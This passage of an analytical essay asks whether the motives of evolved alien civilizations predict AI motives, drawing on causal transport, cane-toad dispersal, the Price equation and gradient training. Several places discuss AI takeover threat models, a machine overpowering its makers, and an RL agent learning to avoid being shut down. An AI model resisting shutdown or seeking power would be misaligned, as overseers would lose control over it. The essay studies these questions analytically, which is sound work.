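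| Population | Share with a drive | Share that expand, with the drive | Share that expand, without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved civilizations | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Artificial agents, no other difference | 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Artificial agents that travel more cheaply | 10% | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Artificial agents under close supervision | 10% | 20% | 2% | 4% |

The share of artificial agents with a drive is the same in the last three rows, but the answer ranges from 4 to 33 percent. People who argue about whether AI will have inherited drives are therefore arguing about only one of the numbers that affect the answer. In the last two rows, the rates no longer come from the alien data, so someone has to estimate them from engineering, experiments on AI or a theory of what agents do.

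In this example, aliens would also provide the least evidence about the cases that matter most for predicting AI. Civilizations without the drive to spread contribute only 2 of the 42 percentage points for aliens, but agents without it contribute 9 of the 14 points for AI. To predict AI, we would mainly need to know how evolved civilizations behave without that drive, and such civilizations are rare. We would expect about two in a sample of ten. If neither expanded, the true rate of expansion among such civilizations could plausibly be 10 percent or 30 percent, since even at 30 percent, neither of the two would expand about half the time. Changing the rate from 10 to 30 percent would raise the figure for AI from 14 to 32 percent, but the figure for aliens only from 42 to 46 percent.

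### Differences that no formula can remove

The formula works only if the trait we correct for varies in the population we have studied. Degtiar and Rose mention researchers who want to apply results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. They cannot correct for hospital type, because every patient in the study attended a teaching hospital and no patient in the target population does. The same problem arises when we compare aliens with AI, because every evolved civilization has a history of natural selection and a neural network trained by engineers does not. If that history affects expansion only through traits that vary among the aliens, such as a dispersal drive, we can correct for those traits. If it also affects expansion through something all evolved minds share, we cannot learn from any sample of evolved aliens what happens without that history.

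The comparison also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of agent in the target population has some counterpart in the population we have studied. Bostrom's machine that wants only to count grains of sand probably has no counterpart among evolved civilizations. The formula requires the share of sand-counting civilizations that expand, but there might be none to observe. We could still guess by assuming that behavior changes smoothly as goals become stranger, but the guess would then depend more on that assumption than on evidence about aliens.

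Researchers can also easily pick a trait that only stands in for the one that matters. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers have no record of age and use language skill as a substitute. If New Yorkers learn the language earlier in life than people in Los Angeles, people with the same test score will be younger in New York. The response to treatment depends on age, so matching people by score gives the wrong answer.

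A similar mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose we cannot observe a civilization's drives directly but can read its literature, and that 90 percent of the civilizations that celebrate exploration in their books have the dispersal drive. With the numbers from before, 46 percent of them expand (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1). Language models learned to write from human books, and nearly all of them can write enthusiastically about exploration. Someone who matched AI systems to aliens by what they write would estimate that about 46 percent of the systems would expand. If only 10 percent of the systems have the drive and the other causes of expansion work as they do in aliens, the correct figure is still 14 percent.

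More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same observed frequencies can fit two causal explanations, only one of which requires a correction. If we suspect that every relevant cause might differ between two populations, we can't apply findings from one to the other. Anyone who does so is assuming that at least some of the causes are the same, and ought to say which.

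### Choosing a class for its answer

Because so many classes are available, people can find one that supports what they already believe. Someone worried about AI might compare it with newly arrived species or colonial powers, which have often done great harm to those already there, while someone less worried might choose calculators and washing machines, which have never done such harm. Participants in online debates call this "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other's class with one that better suits its own view, and neither says which causes AI shares with the class it chose.

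The two inferences that people most often draw from aliens invite them to choose whichever class of agents suits their conclusion. The inference from silence groups AI with alien civilizations, so the aliens' apparent failure to expand counts as good news about AI. The inference from origin puts AI in a different class, so the aliens' probable ambition doesn't count as bad news. Someone could defend both, for example by arguing that the same physical limits hold back aliens and machines but their motives have different sources. Without such an account, they are treating aliens as evidence about AI only when the evidence is reassuring.

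A good test of a chosen class is whether we would still accept it if the evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. Suppose astronomers found that nearly every old planetary system had been taken apart for materials. Someone who now cites the empty sky might then object that aliens evolved and AI did not, rather than accept the finding as strong evidence that AI will do the same. If so, they should give that objection some weight now. The choice is also suspect if a small change in the definition of the class greatly changes the answer and nobody can say why the first definition was better.

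Broad classes are only a starting point. April's average rainfall is a sensible basis for tomorrow's forecast until we look at a satellite image. Similarly, researchers should rely less on a general figure for civilizations as they learn more about how particular AI systems behave, provided that what they learn bears on the same question.

### Imagined aliens and circular evidence

Claims about alien motives have to come from a theory, and a subtler failure occurs when it is the same theory that the alien example is supposed to support.

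The physicist Olson shows how this can begin in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017). He supposes that two distant civilizations both spread as far as they can at the same constant speed, and that neither is willing to share or fight. He then calculates where their territories would meet and how much space would be left for the one that started later. If humanity saw such a civilization today, our possible share of the universe would shrink for nearly any plausible distance and speed. Over a wide range of speeds, moving the other civilization from fairly close by to eight billion light-years away would change our final volume by less than a factor of two.

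Olson cites Omohundro and Bostrom on the convergence claim to support the idea that such ambitious civilizations are plausible. He adds that even if most advanced aliens had given up worldly gain, accidents with badly designed superintelligence could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. This isn't circular, because Olson assumes that some civilizations are ambitious and studies what follows, and his geometry would be correct even if the convergence claim were false.

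The argument becomes circular if someone then cites Olson's expanding civilizations as evidence that artificial agents will expand. Suppose a reader gives the convergence claim a 60 percent chance of being true. She infers from it that advanced civilizations probably expand, notices that an AI would also be an advanced agent, and raises her confidence in convergence to 80 percent. But her only reason to believe in expanding civilizations was the convergence claim itself. She has observed nothing new, so her confidence should still be 60 percent.

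Reassuring arguments can be circular too. Someone might assume that any truly intelligent being would see that conquest is pointless, conclude that advanced aliens are peaceful, and then cite those aliens as a reason not to fear intelligent machines. The aliens are peaceful only because of the initial assumption, so they add no evidence about machines.

One can check for circular reasoning by asking whether the claim about aliens would still hold if the convergence claim were false. If it would not, the aliens illustrate the convergence claim but are not evidence for it. The dependence is often a few sources back, for instance in a paper about interstellar travel that takes its account of motives from Omohundro or Bostrom.

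We can argue for alien ambition without circular reasoning, but each way of doing so limits what we can conclude about AI. If we argue that natural selection produces the ambition, the argument doesn't depend on convergence, but it attributes the ambition to an inherited drive, and we have to correct for how rare such drives may be in machines. If we argue from what people and companies do with money and territory, they are the evidence, and we could compare them with AI directly. Seeing an expanding civilization would give us new evidence, but it would be weak if an inherited drive could explain the expansion.

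### Are all successors alike?

One recent argument tries to avoid much of this difficulty by claiming that spacefaring civilizations will be similar, whoever their ancestors were. People who study the long-term future have developed this similarity hypothesis because it affects what humanity should try to prevent. If other civilizations would use the stars much as our descendants would, human extinction would destroy less of the universe's potential value than many assume, and making sure that humanity's successors turn out well would become relatively more important.

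Supporters of the hypothesis argue that we know very little about what any civilization's distant successors would do, so by default we should expect about as much good from one set of successors as from another, unless we find that humanity is strongly unusual in some way. They add that the range of possible founders may be narrower than it looks, because founders are the winners of a long series of contests. Carbon and water are common and chemically versatile, so life based on them may arise earliest and most often. Only certain planets would let such life develop technology quickly, and only certain species on them would do so, perhaps social animals with large brains and grasping limbs. Within that species, some regions, states and companies would pull ahead of the rest. In the end, only a small group might shape the first superintelligent machines, which on Earth could be ten people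 or ten thousand.

Evolution could also make the founders alike by producing the same solutions in different species. Selection tends to favor cooperation among relatives and among individuals who meet repeatedly, so many species might evolve something like loyalty and a concern for reputation. Any economy with scarce goods and specialized workers might need rules about property and ways to punish cheats. Finally, some civilizations would destroy themselves before leaving home, and those worst at cooperating might be the most likely to do so.

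This is the right kind of argument, because it depends on finding causes that different civilizations share. Many of its steps are speculative, as its supporters acknowledge, but some are reasonable. The presumption of similarity is weaker. Suppose two factories make coins by unknown methods. We would give a coin from either factory an even chance of landing heads. If a coin from the first factory then landed heads a hundred times in a row, we would change our minds about that coin, but not about a coin from the second factory unless we thought the two used similar methods. In the same way, ignorance can justify giving aliens and AI the same probability at the outset, but it doesn't justify treating a discovery about one as evidence about the other.

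The contests also provide more evidence about the people who build the machines than about the machines. Suppose clever, wealthy and competitive individuals direct the work in every civilization that builds superintelligent AI. Their machines would have similar motives only if the builders managed to pass on their own aims, or if the methods of construction tended to produce the same unintended ones. People worried about AI disagree mainly about whether engineers can give an AI system the aims they want, so we cannot take the answer for granted when assessing the hypothesis.

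The question of expansion raises a further difficulty, because the hypothesis is about spacefaring civilizations and its supporters give more weight to those whose successors will take more resources. A civilization that stays home takes hardly any, so it hardly counts. Even if every expanding civilization had the same values, we would still not know how many civilizations could have expanded and chose not to.

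## What natural selection would make an alien want

The argument that aliens would be ambitious because they evolved depends on three claims: natural selection shaped them, it gave them a motive that favors expansion, and that motive still influences them once they can build starships. Biologists have good reasons to accept the first claim and some striking evidence for the second, but they know much less about the third.

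### Selection on other planets

The biologist Richard Dawkins argued for the first step in his 1983 paper "Universal Darwinism". Living things have parts that work together as if someone had designed them, such as the lens and retina of an eye. Dawkins argued by elimination that only natural selection could explain this. Chance could not assemble an eye all at once. The older theory that animals pass on improvements they acquire through use also fails, because exercise strengthens muscles but light passing through a lens does not make it clearer. Selection can build an eye because it accumulates small improvements.

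Natural selection does not depend on anything specific to Earth. *Universal Selection Theory* restates Dawkins's conclusion that if we found life elsewhere, we would have very good reasons to suspect that it had evolved by natural selection. In a 2015 Edge interview, *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, Dawkins said that selection could begin wherever there is coded information that copies itself and affects its own chances of being copied. *Darwin's aliens* also argues that aliens will undergo natural selection, but treats this as a conclusion that needs defending.

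Biologists still argue about whether selection alone explains adaptation. *Universal Darwinism*, a Cambridge Philosophical Society talk given almost forty years after Dawkins's paper, defended the weaker claim that adaptation always requires some interplay of variation and selection at some point in a system's history. That claim is enough here, because even aliens who had long since redesigned themselves would have started out with motives that selection gave their ancestors.

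### Similar problems, similar motives

An evolved alien's motives may be easier to predict than its anatomy, because some problems are the same everywhere. In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Todd and Miller argue that intelligent organisms probably face similar challenges wherever they evolve, and they look for universal adaptations in searching, avoiding harm and signaling to others. They expect evolution to reuse the mechanisms that meet these challenges for more abstract thinking, leaving traces of their old uses. For example, an alien engineer looking for a new alloy might use mental mechanisms that once helped its ancestors find food.

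We can reasonably expect evolved aliens to have something like hunger, fear and an interest in rivals. It is harder to predict how much would satisfy them. Hunger normally stops when an animal is full, since overeating is harmful. Contests for status or mates have no such limit, because success depends on having more than one's rivals, who are trying to do the same. Aliens who inherited a desire for wealth from such contests might keep wanting more long after they had met every bodily need. But their aim would be to outdo their neighbors, which they could do without leaving home.

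### Cane toads at the front

The inherited drive most relevant to expansion would be a tendency to move into new territory. Biologists have watched one evolve in cane toads, which people brought to northeastern Australia in 1935. *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reported that the front of the invasion was advancing about five times as fast as it had at first. According to Live Science, the researchers waited about 40 miles east of Darwin, where the toads had not yet arrived, and measured them as they came. The first to arrive had legs up to 6 percent longer than average. Toads with longer legs also traveled farther over three days, and newer populations had longer legs than older ones.

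The evidence about legs was weak. Freethought Blogs' *Welcome, toad overlords* (2006) reproduces the graphs, in which leg length explains 34 percent of the variation in distance traveled, but a population's age explains only 5 percent of the variation in leg length. The later *It is lonely at the front* reports that legs first became shorter as the toads crossed Australia and then longer again at the front. *Locomotor performance in an invasive species* (Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues, 2010) found that toads from the front had more endurance than others but were no faster.

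The evidence about movement is much better. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford et al., 2021) combines 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads in Australia, Hawai'i and French Guiana, where the species is native. Toads in French Guiana and Hawai'i mostly stayed put. Across tropical Australia, the distance toads covered rose from about 20 meters a day to about 200. They seem to have first stopped returning to the same shelter and only later started traveling farther each night. Much of this change is inherited, since *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry et al., 2016) reports that the offspring of toads at the invasion front also disperse rapidly.

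### How spreading selects for spreading

Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, call the mechanism spatial sorting. Only the toads that travel farthest reach the front, so they breed with each other there. Some got there through endurance and others by keeping to a straight line, and their offspring can inherit both traits. Shine and colleagues compare this to a race between rowboats with randomly chosen crews. If the organizers occasionally stop the race and swap rowers between boats that are close together, some of the leading boats end up with even better crews.

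Suppose, with invented numbers, that toads move 10 kilometers a year on average, but those that reach the front average 16. If their offspring inherit 30 percent of that advantage, the next generation at the front will average 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 11.8 kilometers a year. The fastest of those then breed with each other, and the average rises again.

A strong tendency to spread can evolve without helping any individual live longer or have more offspring. In a computer model by Shine, Brown and Phillips, dispersal had no effect on the number of offspring, but genes for dispersal still became common at the front within 100 generations. In real toads, traveling fast may even be harmful, because it causes spinal injuries and the most mobile toads die at a higher rate.

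### Experiments with a control group

Three laboratory experiments with smaller organisms compared invasions with and without evolution to see how much of the acceleration would happen anyway. Nobody can make that comparison for the toad invasion. In each experiment, populations spread along rows of containers, and in some rows the researchers stopped good dispersers from building up at the front.

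In *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016) grew thale cress, a small weed, in rows of pots, starting every row with equal shares of 14 genetic types. To prevent evolution in the control rows, they replaced each new generation of seedlings with the same number of random plants from the original stock. After six generations in rows without gaps, the evolving populations had spread 11 percent farther than the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Where the gaps between pots were 12 times as long as the average distance a seed travels, the evolving populations spread three times as far as the controls. The plants at the front had become taller and better at competing in crowded pots, and their seeds traveled farther.

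Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let eighteen populations of bean beetles spread through Petri dishes of black-eyed peas. In nine of the populations, they randomly shuffled the beetles among the dishes after every round of dispersal, keeping the number in each dish the same. After ten generations, the nine unshuffled populations had spread 8.9 percent farther on average than the shuffled ones. The variance in speed was 41 times as large among the unshuffled populations, which included the two slowest in the experiment.

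*Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne, 2017) did much the same with flour beetles, comparing 28 ordinary populations with 29 shuffled ones over eight generations. The ordinary populations spread 6 percent faster. Beetles from their leading edge dispersed more readily than the shuffled beetles but multiplied about 10 percent more slowly, perhaps because harmful mutations had built up in the small groups there.

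In unbroken habitat, then, a few generations of evolution sped up spreading only slightly on average, and the effect on any single population was hard to predict. The effect was much larger in the plants with the widest gaps, but a few seeds could cross even those gaps, and their descendants took over the next pot. In Hawai'i, where dry ground makes long trips risky, the toads did not evolve to travel farther. Selection can favor crossing a gap only if some individuals already get across. No animal reaches another star by accident, so the plant result does not carry over to the gaps between stars.

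Spatial sorting also happens only while a species is spreading into new territory. In the parts of Australia that the toads colonized long ago, they are about as sedentary as in their native range. A species that builds starships has probably lived on a full planet for many generations, with no empty land where its most restless members could gain an advantage. Sorting might start again among colonists already in space, but it can't explain why the first of them left.

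### When the surroundings change

Natural selection produces behavior that worked in the past, and animals keep behaving that way after it stops working. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which for millions of years was the sea. On a beach lit by hotels, many crawl inland and die. The turtles are following a cue that helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than aiming to leave as many descendants as possible.

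Many drives also appear only under the right conditions. Shine, Alford and colleagues found that even in French Guiana some toads sometimes travel far, for instance on wet nights. They also mention that most Komodo dragons never leave the valley where they hatched, although they can navigate and travel very well. An alien might likewise feel an urge to explore when it sees an open plain or an unclaimed island, but not when an astronomer describes a suitable planet.

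No alien's ancestors were ever rewarded for crossing interstellar space. Even the trip from the Sun to the nearest star would take more than forty years at a tenth of the speed of light. An alien who wanted to make such a trip would be applying an old motive to a new object. This is quite possible, since people do it all the time when they collect stamps or climb mountains. But we can't tell from the original motive which new objects it will attach to.

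Human birth rates show that a drive can persist while its original effect weakens. Sexual desire and affection for children led our ancestors to have large families. People still feel both, but they now have contraception and many other things to do, and birth rates have fallen far below their old levels, especially in rich countries. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) reports that births worldwide peaked in 2012 and the number of children under five peaked in 2017. Projections show the world population shrinking within a few generations. If aliens went through the same change, population growth would not push them to leave their planet.

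Vallstrom suggests that low birth rates may be an adaptation, since theory predicts slower breeding where life is safe but crowded and competitive. That is hard to believe where the average woman has well under two children, because the average family line is shrinking. But low birth rates may not last. Suppose 1 percent of a population averages three children per woman and everyone else averages 1.4. If children have families the size of their parents', the 1 percent will be half the population in about six generations. That is a big assumption, since children often leave the way of life they grew up in. Still, a civilization that has had contraception for thousands of years might consist mostly of people who directly want many children.

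In *Galactic Extremism*, Scharf (2019) thinks that extremists, or a threat to the whole species, might be likelier causes of expansion to the stars than population growth. He doubts that people have ever expanded because they ran out of room, and points out that overcrowding does not seem to have driven Genghis Khan or the Romans. If Darwinian selection is universal, individuals in every species should differ, and some may be unusually ruthless or devoted to an idea.

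### Would evolution do it again?

Humans are the only evolved civilization we know of, so the motives we expect in others depend on how much of our own history was luck. The best-known dispute about this is between the paleontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris. Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life were rerun, small accidents would change its course and nothing like humans would appear. Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that similar traits evolve repeatedly. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved eyes with a lens and retina. He thinks something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

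Sterelny notes in *Dawkins Vs. Gould* that Gould and Dawkins, who argued about evolution for decades, both accepted that selection produced complex abilities such as human vision and bat echolocation. Gould was unsure which abilities would evolve a second time.

The philosopher Russell Powell takes a position between the two in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). Powell argues that many supposed repetitions are weak evidence because the species inherited much of the same developmental machinery. Two related animals that evolve similar limbs may be using genes from a shared ancestor, which aliens would not have. Powell finds the case for repetition stronger for minds, since insects, octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved brains that build a picture of the world around them. But only one lineage has developed a culture that accumulates technology, and Powell doubts that this would happen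 often.

The closest thing to rerunning history is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve flasks of nearly identical *E. coli* bacteria. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose, and the bacteria have now gone through more than 75,000 generations. The twelve populations have evolved alike in many ways. All have larger cells than their ancestor and can no longer feed on the sugar ribose, and by 50,000 generations they grew about 70 percent faster than the ancestor when the two competed.

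The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria in only one flask had begun to feed on it. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then thawed samples frozen earlier in the experiment and let them evolve again. Citrate eaters reappeared only in samples from generation 20,000 or later, so an earlier mutation had apparently made the change possible, or at least much more likely. This supports Gould's view. But other researchers later obtained citrate eaters dozens of times, in some cases within about a dozen generations, by giving the bacteria little else to live on. Strong selection can therefore routinely produce a trait that would otherwise look like a rare accident.

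We should be careful about applying either result to aliens. The twelve populations had the same ancestor and the same food, so they probably resemble one another far more than life on two planets would. Still, the experiment suggests that we should expect repetition mainly where selection is strong and constant. Every animal always has to find energy and avoid injury, so motives that serve those ends should be common. Curiosity about distant places helps only some species, and only sometimes, so, like the ability to eat citrate, it should evolve less often.

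Much of the dispute also concerns how many civilizations there are, a separate question from what they want. Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, conclude that once life has begun, most of the major steps toward complex organisms can happen fairly readily. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* points out that our existence resulted from one particular pathway, so we can't say whether a similar planet would follow it. If intelligence is very rare, there are few aliens to learn from, but those that exist still evolved the abilities a civilization needs.

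### Vallstrom's contented aliens

Most arguments from evolution to alien motives predict ambition. Vallstrom uses evolution to predict that old civilizations and their machine successors will lack ambition, and suggests this could explain why we see no signs of aliens.

Success in hunting depends heavily on luck. Large-game hunters among the Hadza of Tanzania succeeded only about once in 37 hunting days in the wet season. A hunter with a whole carcass gains little from the last few meals on it, while the same meat could keep an unlucky neighbor alive. If the neighbor returns the favor later, both survive bad spells that would have killed a hunter who shared with nobody. Selection can therefore favor cooperation, and it does so more easily when extra resources are worth little to whoever has them.

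Vallstrom then defines diminishing returns more strictly than economists do. If f(x) is the benefit from an amount x of resources, returns diminish only if f grows no faster than any root of x, however high:

for every n, f(x) ≤ c · x^(1/n) once x is large enough

Here c is a constant that may depend on n. The logarithm meets this condition, and studies have found that people's satisfaction with life rises roughly with the logarithm of their income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Vallstrom argues that as a civilization grows richer, extra resources matter less and less to it and cooperation becomes easier, until it has no reason to do anything as drastic as colonizing a whole galaxy.

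Vallstrom's evidence that wealth makes people cooperative is mixed. Homicide rates fell and many prejudices weakened over the centuries in which people became much richer, but so much else changed that wealth may not be the cause. In one study, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But when people are given money to divide with a stranger, they tend to offer a smaller share of larger sums. In some experiments, people were also more willing to lie when more money was at stake. These experiments don't test the claim closely, though, because they raise the prize rather than the players' wealth.

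The inference from diminishing returns to staying home is even weaker, because expansion is still worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the loss. Suppose a civilization values resources by their natural logarithm, owns one star and could get a hundred billion. Success would add ln(100,000,000,000), or about 25 units of value. If launching a self-copying probe uses a billionth of the civilization's resources, the loss is about a billionth of a unit. The launch would be worthwhile even with a one in a million chance of success. Such a civilization would stay home only if the payoff were too distant to matter or its members objected to using the stars.

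Vallstrom assumes that cooperative societies would want a good reason before making such an impact. But if the other stars had no inhabitants, it isn't clear whose interests these societies would be considering. Creatures can also cooperate closely within their own group and treat outsiders terribly, as Genghis Khan's armies did. Cooperation might even make expansion easier, since nobody could build a starship without a great deal of it.

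The argument fails completely for agents whose goals have no diminishing returns to resources. Bostrom's sand-counting machine would be one if it wanted to count as many grains as possible, because twice the matter would let it make and count twice as many. Evolved creatures could have goals like that too. A civilization that wants as many happy people as possible would gain in proportion to the number of planets it settled, even if each person's happiness rises only with the logarithm of wealth.

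Vallstrom answers that machines would face the same pressure to cooperate if they meet the conditions for evolution. But that pressure comes from dealing repeatedly with others who can refuse to help. A machine that had already overpowered its makers and had no rivals nearby would not need anyone's help.

### What we can and can't say

The best-supported claims about alien motives are general. If complex aliens exist, natural selection almost certainly shaped them or their makers. Those that evolved would have inherited motives that function like hunger and fear, and individuals would differ in how strongly they felt them. Those that built a technological civilization must be able to cooperate in large groups, though not necessarily with outsiders.

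It is also well established that selection can strengthen a tendency to spread. It has done so in a plant, two beetles and a toad, but only while they were moving into empty space they could reach. We can reasonably guess that some alien species underwent the same selection as they spread across their planets. We can be much less certain that the tendency would last through thousands of settled generations.

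The claim that evolved aliens would want to settle other stars is a guess, and so is the claim that wealth would make them content to stay home. Both extend motives that evolved on one planet to a choice that no ancestor faced. Any figure for the share of civilizations with an inherited drive to settle other stars would be made up, and biologists have observed nothing that conflicts with either 10 percent or 90 percent.

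## How natural selection and gradient-based training compare

Knowing what natural selection makes aliens want would help us predict what AI will want only if training shapes motives in a similar way. The two processes follow mathematically similar rules for how change happens, but an agent's motives depend mostly on what the process rewards.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the American scientist George Price published an equation for how a trait changes from one generation to the next. The trait can be anything we can measure, such as leg length or the share of its effort that an agent spends gathering resources. If θ is an individual's value and θ̄ is the population's average, the change in the average is

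Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w · Δθ)

Here w is an individual's relative fitness, the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(w, θ), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. In the second term, Δθ is the difference in the trait between parents and their copies, and E averages it over the population, giving more weight to parents with many copies.

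Suppose two variants are equally common, and one devotes 0.2 of its effort to gathering resources while the other devotes 0.6, for an average of 0.4. If the first leaves one copy and the second leaves three, the second will make up three-quarters of the next generation, and the average will rise to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. The Price equation gives the same increase of 0.1, which is the covariance between relative fitness (0.5 and 1.5) and effort. If every copy also devoted 0.05 less than its parent, the equation's second term would be −0.05 and the average would rise only to 0.45.

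Now suppose the variants are computer programs, and people copy the ones that finish a task with few resources. If the frugal variant leaves three copies and the greedy one leaves one, the average falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The equation is the same in both cases, and it gives a direction of change only after we supply the numbers of copies, so we can't use it to find out whether selection will favor greed.

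### One formula for both processes

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derived from the Price equation a formula that also covers AI training:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

In this version, θ can be the average of a population or the parameters of a single neural network. The other terms have counterparts in both processes.

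| Term | In natural selection | In gradient-based training |
|---|---|---|
| f, the force | How steeply fitness rises with each trait | How steeply performance rises with each parameter |
| M, the metric | How much the traits vary in the population, separately and together | The step size, which some methods adjust for each parameter |
| b, the bias | Differences between parents and their offspring | Momentum, which keeps parameters moving the way they were already going |
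| ξ, the noise | Luck in who survives and reproduces | Which examples happen to be in the current batch |

In the example where greed is advantageous, the variance of effort is 0.04 and relative fitness rises by 2.5 for each unit of effort, so Mf is 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.1, as before.

For training, take a single network that devotes 0.4 of its effort to gathering resources. Suppose the engineers want 0.2 and define the error as the squared distance from that target, (θ − 0.2)². At 0.4 the slope of the error is 2 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step gives

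θ_new = 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.36

Further steps bring the network closer to 0.2. If the engineers had set the target at 0.9, the slope would have been −1 and the first step would have moved the network up to 0.5, the same value the population reached when the greedy variant left three copies. Both processes can therefore increase or reduce greed, depending on the criterion.

Frank describes the formula as a way of dividing any change into parts, not as a hypothesis that evidence could refute. It also fits Newton's method for finding the top of a curve and Bayes's rule for updating probabilities. A spam filter that updates its estimates by Bayes's rule fits the formula without wanting territory, so sharing the formula does not imply sharing motives.

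*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) identifies a more substantial similarity between natural selection and AI training. Both find good designs by tracing successes and failures back to the genes or parameters that contributed to them. This helps explain why both can produce impressive abilities, but it doesn't settle what those abilities will be for.

The formula also shows that selection, unlike gradient-based training, needs variation. If every individual devoted exactly 0.4 of its effort to gathering resources, the variance would be zero and nothing would change until a mutation appeared. Training would still change a network with the same value, because the engineers calculate the slope directly.

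### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

A program can train a neural network without calculating a gradient by making small random changes, or mutations, to the network's parameters and keeping or rejecting them with a probability that depends on the error. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that this procedure becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added as the mutations become very small. The noise disappears when averaged over many runs. In simulations of both shallow and deep networks, they also saw the match with mutations that were not vanishingly small.

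A simplified model shows why. Let F be fitness and let m be a small random mutation, equally likely to point in any direction. The mutation changes fitness by about ∇F · m. Suppose the mutant replaces its parent with probability ½ + k(∇F · m), so that a fitter mutant wins slightly more often. The average step is then

E[m(½ + k ∇F · m)] = kσ²∇F

where σ² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. Uphill mutations win more often than downhill ones, the sideways movements cancel out, and what remains points along the gradient.

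For a living population to behave like this, several conditions have to hold:

- Fitness depends on the genome in a way that never changes.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers with a fixed length.
- Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction.
- Each mutation either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one appears.
- Individuals do not mix their genes.

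The condition that genes mix thoroughly through the whole population can replace the last two, but it rules out a split into separate species.

No real population meets these conditions exactly, though some of the failures probably have little to do with motives. For instance, DNA has four letters instead of continuous numbers, which is no obvious reason to expect ambition. The noise also differs, because a random batch of training examples tends to move related parameters together, whereas random mutations in this model move each one independently. This difference can affect how fast a network learns and which of several good solutions it reaches.

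The condition that fitness does not change matters much more. In a patch of low bushes, a bush that grows a trunk gets more light and shades its neighbors. Once all the bushes have trunks, none gets more light than before, and each grows wood with energy it could have put into fruit. How tall a plant needs to be depends on how tall its rivals are. Contests for status work the same way, which is one reason to expect evolved creatures to keep wanting more.

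A network that learns to predict a fixed collection of text has no rivals. Engineers sometimes add them, as when they train game-playing programs against copies of themselves. Training agents by making them compete for resources would share with natural selection the feature most likely to produce ambition.

### What each process scores

In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that natural selection gave animals strong innate drives for power, status, dominance and reproduction. Language models are shaped by imitating human text, earning rewards on tasks and keeping users engaged. The pressure to keep users engaged would more naturally produce an innate wish to please them than an urge to conquer anything.

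The difference is clearest for survival. An animal that ignores leopards leaves few descendants, so fear of leopards becomes common. When a network predicts the next word badly, the training procedure changes its parameters and moves on to the next batch. Nothing the network does in this phase can affect its survival, so there is no pressure toward self-preservation. Boudry and Friederich describe intelligence and survival as decoupled in AI.

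Survival and success in training are more closely linked in reinforcement learning. If a program learns a video game in which the character's death stops the scoring, it will learn to keep the character alive. An agent on a long office task might learn to avoid anything that ends the task early, which could include a person shutting it down. But keeping a task going is a much narrower aim than continuing to exist. Companies also keep some models and drop others, which might be another way of selecting for survival.

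The processes also differ in whether anyone chooses the criterion. In nineteenth-century England, soot blackened the trees around industrial cities and dark peppered moths became common, because birds could see the pale ones more easily. When the air got cleaner, the pale moths returned. Nobody chose either color, whereas AI engineers choose what to score and can penalize greed. But they can only score what they can describe and measure.

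### Building a learner or adjusting one

Natural selection changes genomes, which help build brains that then learn for themselves, whereas gradient-based training directly adjusts the network that produces the behavior. This difference has become important in the debate about AI motives, partly because of an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warned in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

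*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, the book's online supplement, notes that the human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes, and that much of it is repetitive. A large neural network can store far more. At two bytes each, the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the genome's small size helps explain why some people are truly honest and loyal. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, but a genome can't hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. The simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make them good friends. A neural network has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to sound loyal in each situation without being loyal in general.

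Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about friendship also applies to ambition, although they do not draw this conclusion. Power was useful to our ancestors in more situations than a genome could list, so a general taste for status may have been the simplest way to make them seek it. A neural network has room to learn separately when gathering resources raises its score and when it doesn't. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about friendship, trained systems should also be less likely than aliens to have a general desire for power.

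How much less likely this is depends on how networks store what they learn. Yudkowsky and Soares make what they call a wild guess that the language models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns. They thought the 2025 models were already less shallow. An agent trained on thousands of different tasks may do better with one general habit than with thousands of special ones, and a general habit of gathering resources would look much more like an inherited drive.

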